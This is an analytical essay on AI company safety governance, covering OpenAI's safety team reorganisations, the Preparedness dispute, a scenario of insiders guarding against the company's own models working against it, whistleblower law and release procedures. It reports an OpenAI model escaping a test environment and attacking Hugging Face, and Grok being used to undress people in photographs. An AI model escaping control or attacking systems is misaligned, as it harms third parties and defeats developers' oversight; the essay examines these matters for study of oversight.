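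On 25 September 2024, the day Murati announced that she was leaving, Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new Mission Alignment team, which was meant to promote the company's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had shut the team down in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Gizmodo says the team seems to have been Superalignment's successor, though it admits that it might be missing some details. But a seven-person team assigned to promote the mission was no replacement for a research group with a claim on a fifth of the computing power.

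Achiam left in July 2026 after almost nine years. He had been considering leaving for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier developer, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026).

Johannes Heidecke's departure the same month mattered more for the organisation. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run Safety Systems, the main group of safety teams, since 2024. He left after a reorganisation that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would temporarily run Safety Systems. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a Substack essay, notes that Glaese reports to Chen. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less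 than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

*OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives Chen's reasons. He said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

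Both the safety and commercial factions lost people that summer, so it was not simply a commercial victory. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who left her post because of illness. One of the outlet's sources called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Authority moved to Brockman, who took over the ChatGPT business, and to Chen's research organisation. Both men had backgrounds in building models, so they belonged to neither side in the usual account of a conflict between safety and money.

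### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up another team, Preparedness, in late 2023 to find out whether new models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons, and to design ways to contain those risks. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. After his successor also left the post in 2025, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. But OpenAI still had a head of preparedness in July 2026, according to Jackson Chen's Engadget article *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

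In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reported reason for disbanding the team was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

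OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) added the denial to the top of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, along with an admission that the outlet should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

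The headlines overstate the difference between the two accounts. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether people arranged in this way are still a team. Constantin originally worried that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI answered that one person, Jain, does, but it did not say whether she has her own staff to combine the findings, or what happens if the cybersecurity lead wants to hold a model back and the other leads don't.

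### Beside the builders or apart from them

The main argument for putting safety staff among the model builders is that they can get involved earlier. A team that first sees a model shortly before launch can find problems, but by then the builders have made most of the decisions that caused them. Others favor a separate team because somebody has to be able to object, which is harder for people whose own manager is responsible for making the model stronger. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives both arguments and leaves the question open.

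Embedded and separate safety teams may be better at fixing different kinds of flaw. Suppose a new model has ten flaws, eight of which are easy to fix early in training and two of which require a month's delay. Embedded staff might fix all eight but fail to get the delay. A separate team that arrives late might fix only five of the eight but get the delay. Which arrangement is safer depends on how bad the last two flaws are, and in a frontier model they could be very bad.

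Merging research and safety under one head also changes who hears about disagreements between them. If the two have separate heads who cannot agree, someone above them has to decide and so learns of the problem, whereas a single head can settle it alone. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety decisions, but its part-time directors need someone to bring disputes to them. However, a separate safety team has little useful to tell the board if it is the last to hear about everything.

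Some evidence suggests that OpenAI could still be cautious after the merger. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, would reach the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. Tom's Guide reports that it moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments and considered tighter limits on access. However, this was soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI would have shown some caution under almost any structure.

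David Robinson, who worked in Safety Systems, spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft its policy on catastrophic risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

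Robinson wanted companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone built much more capable systems. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his view that OpenAI's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

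Iterative deployment is reasonable because real use exposes faults that no laboratory test would find, and it is better to find them while models are weak. Robinson's objection has force when a mistake cannot be undone. His complaint about culture also complicates the argument over reporting lines, because leaders who are confident they can fix whatever goes wrong may overrule a separate safety team as readily as an embedded one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of outlook, but the pace made that next to impossible.

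### What ten people could do

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had already considered what safety staff might achieve under worse conditions. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a rushing company where ten employees take seriously the danger that the company's own models might work against it, while its leaders talk about AI risk but don't take that danger seriously. He thinks this situation is quite likely at some companies, and worries that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a long lead over its competitors.

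In Shlegeris's scenario, the company lets people get on with whatever they take up, so the ten employees have some freedom. They have very little political capital, and can only make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Whatever they introduce must therefore use few of the company's resources, and Shlegeris sometimes pictures them with 3 percent of its computing power. It must also be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues whose work becomes harder will get the measure removed. This rules out a compulsory review before launch or a month's delay. The ten can do complicated things only within their own team.

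Shlegeris still thinks ten people are far better than none. He wants every major developer to have a few, and he wants the much larger number of worried researchers outside the companies to produce work that the ten can adopt with little effort.

Several readers thought Shlegeris was too hopeful. His figure of 3 percent had started as 1 percent, on the reasoning that ten people among a thousand researchers might get a proportional share. One commenter persuaded him to raise it because some of what the ten wanted would be useful to the company anyway. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also started from 1 percent but lowered it to about 0.3 percent. He argued that safety staff need less computing power than capability teams, and that the company must value their work less, or other researchers would already be doing it. He still thought a team could do useful work with that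 share.

Another commenter remarked that 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment. This can be true even though OpenAI promised 20 percent, because the promise was based on its mid-2023 capacity. If the 20 percent was to be spread over four years, it came to 5 percent of that capacity a year, which is less than 3 percent of the total once capacity has grown by more than two thirds.

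Shah's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" one can do without making someone else's work harder. He argued that even finding out what another team is doing means bothering someone, and that information spreads poorly in a fast-moving company of more than a thousand people unless somebody works at it. One reader replied that he was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Another agreed with Shah, saying that most things in a hurried company only just work, so anyone who wants to change them has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking them.

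If Shah is right, the ten cannot avoid office politics by being unobtrusive, because they will need favours from other teams and must have something to offer in return. Shlegeris's side of the discussion conceded that at least some of the ten would need political skill that is rare among safety researchers. OpenAI's history supports the pessimists. Its chief scientist helped lead the Superalignment team, and the company had publicly promised the team computing power, but the team still could not get it.

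The discussion also covered whether worried employees should stay. Most of the former employees Shlegeris had spoken to left because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere, not mainly in protest. He usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff. A former OpenAI employee replied that distrust of the leadership, but not bad safety policies, had been a significant reason for leaving, and admitted that many policies pushed by safety staff had been valuable mainly as signals. Another commenter feared that companies would decide worried employees always cause trouble and stop hiring them. That fear became more credible in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information.

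### Everyone's job at xAI

xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, may have fewer than ten people working on safety. Former employees told The Verge in early 2026 that safety was a dead organisation at the company. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk had pushed to make the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Half of the founders had left by then. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring for speed.

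These sources were anonymous, and several people who left were starting their own companies, so they may have spoken out of resentment or to impress investors. But CNN had already reported in January that three members of a small safety staff had left within a few weeks.

Musk's answer was that safety is everyone's job, which takes Mark Chen's argument for integration to its limit. OpenAI at least has named people assigned to look for dangers, and an outsider can ask what they found. If everyone is responsible for safety, no particular person has failed when nobody objects. Objecting also seems to have been risky at xAI. A former employee said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

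The consequences became public in the first days of January 2026, when users of Musk's social network X got Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one into xAI on 14 January and sent a letter two days later demanding that it stop. The European Commission began formal proceedings against X on 26 January under its law on online platforms, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider investigation.

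On 9 January the company responded by restricting image generation on X to paying subscribers, a step the British government called insulting to victims. On 14 January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Malaysia restored access later that month.

None of these authorities had an evident ally inside xAI, but in this case they hardly needed one. The pictures were public, so the authorities did not depend on employees for evidence. Musk made the important decisions, so they could treat the company as a single actor and pressure it to stop. It is hard to say whether the blocks, the investigations or the public anger led him to change course, because all three came within days of one another.

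Ofcom and Bonta succeeded only against a fault that anyone with an account could see. If a model that xAI was still testing had a dangerous ability, they would have had no pictures to act on and would have had to hear about it from someone at the company who had looked for it.

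## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of whistleblowers

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between keeping their vested equity and remaining free to criticise the company. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to own it, and an employer normally has no further claim on it. Because much of their pay had come as equity, people who left had a strong financial reason not to tell outsiders what they had seen at OpenAI.

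### How the departure papers worked

OpenAI's termination letter required departing employees to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units, as shown in papers that Vox obtained and the blogger Hasnain quotes. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue. OpenAI's version also included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox reports quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity (IT Brew, 2024).

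The secrecy clause kept the arrangement going because those who had signed could not warn their former colleagues, who kept accepting equity as pay without knowing the condition attached to it. Fortune (2024) reported that Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in 2023, said he had signed only to avoid losing his equity. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), but it left him free to describe the terms.

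Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. It was therefore in force during the board crisis of November 2023, when former employees who shared the directors' doubts about Altman risked losing their equity if they said so.

Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to cancel equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But Vox obtained company documents with both men's signatures. The signatures don't prove that either man had read the clause closely, but they make ignorance a poor excuse. That OpenAI never took anyone's equity is also a weak defence, because the threat could get people to sign even if OpenAI never carried it out.

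### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI changed its policy within about a week of Vox's first report on the exit agreements in mid-May 2024. In a memo on 23 May, it promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an agreement. It also said it would not enforce their promises not to criticise the company, and would remove such promises from its standard exit paperwork. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles.

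OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement clauses excluded those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes the release as covering a majority of past employees. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate mutual terms, so some of those still bound may have been among the best informed. Vox had also reported that OpenAI threatened to exclude departing employees who objected from the occasional sales in which they could turn their equity into cash, which would make a promise not to cancel that equity less valuable to them.

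OpenAI changed course on its exit agreements because one person refused to sign and a journalist published the documents. Labour law had little to do with it. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, had severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, but its decision did not cover supervisors.

Some insiders then turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other securities. In a letter on 1 July 2024, representatives of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had already filed. The SEC has no authority over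 AI safety, but its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators can apply to any company that pays its staff in equity.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether they got it. If staff needed permission, the company would know who was about to report it.

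### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, Right to Warn. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Hilton and three other former OpenAI employees signed by name, but all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The only current employee to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

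The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a critic's vested equity.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
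4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Publishing confidential information is the hardest of these for a company to accept, but the signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, but Altman, the chief executive, was a member of that committee, so an employee with a complaint about him would have wanted to take it elsewhere.

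### Dangerous but lawful

The signatories also explained that existing law did not help them, because ordinary whistleblower protections concern illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated". An engineer who finds that a bank has falsified its accounts can point to a statute, but a researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon may have none to cite, because no law forbids releasing it, and the warning is then just a breach of the researcher's contract.

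Congress has usually closed such gaps after a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues note that accounting fraud at the energy company Enron led to the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that the 2008 financial crisis led to those in the Dodd-Frank Act. Legislators can act earlier in two ways, and California has done some of both. They can protect reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, or they can make the dangerous conduct illegal so that ordinary protections apply.

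### What California protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train a model, and it places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks.

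Any employee who reports a suspected breach of these duties to the government is protected from retaliation, because California already protected reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 adds protection for reporting dangers that don't involve illegal conduct, but only for some employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that these employees must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it more narrowly.

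Contractors and the staff of third-party evaluators have no such protection, although companies often hire contractors to test models. Legislators took contractors out of the bill and cut the maximum penalty for breaking its transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the required danger as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also give expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however destructive, and a chatbot that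 contributes to hundreds of separate deaths over a year.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report such a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law gives no explicit protection for telling the public, even in an emergency. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not forbid companies from asking departing employees never to criticise them in the press. It therefore falls well short of what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for.

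Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Under the text on FindLaw, they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could matter for boards, since OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended heavily on what a few executives chose to tell them. However, LawAI notes that a person needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion may therefore have no claim if the employer works out who sent it and retaliates.

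An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. When deciding whether to order a temporary halt to the retaliation, the court must consider how the retaliation would affect other employees' willingness to speak. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

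The higher burden on the company is valuable because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who, within the previous weeks, had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how little outsiders can establish. But SB 53's rule on dangers would probably not have helped her, since her reported concerns were not about catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Three more dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 again raised the question of how far the law's protection extends.

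The main deterrent to retaliation is the employee's own lawsuit, and state fines add little to it. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union relies mainly on making dangerous conduct illegal. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and its AI Act extends that protection to breaches of the act itself. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law before anyone is hurt, which considerably narrows the gap between dangerous and illegal conduct. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it is not strictly unlawful.

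The directive covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members, which is important because couples often both work in AI. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports about AI developers in November 2025, and the directive began to protect reports under the AI Act in August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office but would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer.

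In the United States, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. This standard for dangers has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before applying it. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. It would cover former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

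The table compares the two American measures, assuming that each person has reasonable grounds for concern and reports to a federal agency.

| Report | SB 53 and existing California law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee: the company has published false claims about its safety plan | Protected | Only if federal law or a specific danger is also involved |
| Safety tester: a model could escape control and do $2 billion of damage in one incident | Protected | Protected |
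| Contractor: the same danger | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Safety tester: a flaw could kill 30 people | Not protected unless it breaks a law | Protected |

Sayidali and colleagues apply the federal standard to the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face in 2026. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned the government. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 casualties, which would have been hard to establish from a weakness in a test environment.

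The federal bill had not passed by early November 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Grassley will then lose his committee chairmanship, but the proposal could well return with Democratic support.

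Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could leave employees in California with less protection than they have now if Congress passed it without whistleblower protections and it displaced those in SB 53. The bill, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

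### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what led past whistleblowers to come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and press reports to record 58 details, giving ranges where the facts were uncertain.

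At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. Only 27 percent had a financial one, but few had much chance of being paid, since only four used a legal process that could have rewarded them. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, and at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside it, which is roughly the sequence that the "Right to Warn" signatories proposed.

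Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 percent, and they suggest a larger share for AI because careers in the field are so lucrative. Thirty percent of the $1 million maximum civil penalty under California's SB 53 is $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. Matching $2 million at that rate would require a penalty of about $6.7 million. Rewards can help enforce existing rules, but when dangerous conduct is lawful, there is no penalty to share.

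Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it, though two later lost it. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, because a list of famous whistleblowers will include few people whose names never came out. They also want the office that handles reports to be well staffed. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics estimate that only 30 to 50 staff sift them. At that rate, each would have to handle two or three tips every working day.

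The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people who spoke up and had some success, so it cannot show how many others kept quiet for the money, as Hilton did at first. The share with moral motives may be much lower among potential whistleblowers. Nearly three quarters of the cases were American. With only 30 cases, chance could shift a figure of 60 percent by some 18 points in either direction. The finding on retaliation probably justifies a warning that it is common, but not an estimate of how often it happens.

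### What companies may fairly keep secret

AI companies have good reasons for confidentiality. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a competitor could copy it from a short description. Secrecy can also protect the public. A leaked account of how to bypass a model's safeguards, or of where its developer stores the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), would help people trying to misuse or steal the model. Staff may also record their doubts less frankly if they expect them to become public. The San Francisco Public Press reports that some safety organisations, including ones with funding from AI companies, have warned that too much compulsory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage.

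These reasons support a duty to keep specific information secret, but they don't support OpenAI's exit agreements, which had former employees promise never to disparage the company. That promise covered opinions as well as secrets. A former employee who said only that the leadership was careless would have revealed no technical information but could still have lost their vested equity.

Companies also have a much weaker case for keeping information from a regulator than from the public, because competitors learn nothing from a confidential report. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly reflects this difference. It gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it again does not cover a researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law. Katyal (2019), in *Private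 Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that companies' property rights in their algorithms have obstructed outside scrutiny, and sees whistleblower protection as one way to restore it.

Companies can fairly ask how well the recipient of a whistleblower's report will protect the information in it. SB 53 does not require anonymity or confidentiality for reports to the attorney general. A secure channel would address both companies' worry about leaks and employees' worry about exposure, and it would cost very little compared with the value of a stolen model.

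### What an insider adds to audits and reports

SB 53 requires developers to report their own critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If no report arrives, officials cannot easily tell whether there was no incident or the company kept quiet about one, but an employee may know. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) therefore value whistleblower protection as a source of transparency beyond what developers disclose.

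Auditors are more independent, but they usually test the model they receive and read the documents they think to request. They may find a flaw without learning that the company's own testers found it three months earlier and were overruled. In the earlier release example, the official risk assessment might include the executives' estimate of the penalty but omit the testers' much higher one. Someone who was in the meeting can tell a regulator that the other estimate existed, who rejected it, and which document to request, perhaps early enough to delay the release. An embedded evaluator might learn the same things, but only if the company lets one in.

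Insiders can also be wrong or biased. At least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a grudge, and Sutskever's memo against Altman relied heavily on claims he had not checked. Tips arrive only when somebody is worried enough to send one, so a lack of tips is not evidence that a developer is safe. An outside body needs insiders' reports to know where to look, and it needs audits to check those reports.

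The body that receives a whistleblower's report also needs the power to act on it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. In at least 40 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. A safety researcher in California has good reason for the same doubt when the danger they want to report is legal.

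## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the power to stop a release

A charity controls OpenAI, so charity law gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, some influence over who can stop the release of an OpenAI model. At most AI companies, California's attorney general may have no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Bonta and Jennings used their influence in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI wanted to change its legal form.

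### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors for misusing its assets, and members of the public usually can't sue either, so the law leaves most enforcement to a public official. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has authority under a state statute on charities. That authority extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as the California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

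In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Jennings opened a review on 9 October and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

Several groups then petitioned the two officials. In April 2025 about ten former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and a number of legal scholars signed an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*. They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control, because its directors owed their duty to the mission and not to investors. A coalition of more than 50 nonprofits and labour groups in California was more concerned about OpenAI's charitable assets, and wanted Bonta to protect them and put them under a charity independent of the company.

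In January 2025, Musk's lawyer asked both officials to let outside bidders set the price of the charity's assets. In February, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for them, but OpenAI's board refused. As a competitor, Musk stood to gain even if he only made the assets more expensive for Altman. In March, a federal judge declined to block the conversion while Musk's lawsuit was pending.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both officials had an interest in taking credit, but Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also said the decision followed talks with their offices. According to MLex, the two officials wrote to the board in September, after reports linked ChatGPT to the deaths of users. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI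 safely and that they would enforce this requirement.

### The conditions of October 2025

Bonta's office signed its memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. Both officials agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the new structure, but neither endorsed it.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new corporation, a stake worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The former employees had kept the nonprofit in control, at least formally. The coalition did not get an independent charity, though the foundation was very rich, and Musk did not get the auction he had sought.

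Under the conditions, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. This right comes with a special class of stock, which the nonprofit's board may choose to give up. The board must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the corporation, weaker rights for that stock or a move out of California. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the proposal. The office cannot veto the proposal, but three weeks is long enough to prepare a request to a court. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

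On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than the general law on public benefit corporations, but it still leaves directors a lot of discretion. The memorandum doesn't define a safety issue, and a launch date is usually a commercial question as well. The mission also includes spreading the benefits of AGI, so a director who sincerely believes that an early release will help humanity can vote for it despite the risk.

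In September 2024 the Safety and Security Committee, which had originally included Altman, became an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Under the 2025 conditions, the committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require further safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. A contract must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send Bonta that contract and notify him before making any material change to the committee's authority.

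The committee already had much of this power. According to the memorandum, it "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, and the approval right follows "current practice". The attorneys general mainly added protection against the committee losing this power. Previously, OpenAI's leaders could have persuaded the board to weaken the committee without telling anyone outside OpenAI.

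Kolter's position addresses the older problem that directors often know too little to overrule management. He cannot be a director of the corporation, but he can attend every meeting of its board and committees. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this raises E, the chance that the superior is informed. But it only makes Kolter as well informed as the corporation's directors, who themselves depend on management for information, as Toner did when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

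### From test results to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for releasing a model. It covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a new model might help an amateur make a biological weapon.

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
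2. The group judges whether the model has reached the "High" threshold. For biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for deeper tests, including by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, staff report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
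4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group only advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group's influence comes partly from the written record, because employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored a warning would therefore risk employees finding out.

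| Who | Powers over a release | Who can overrule them |
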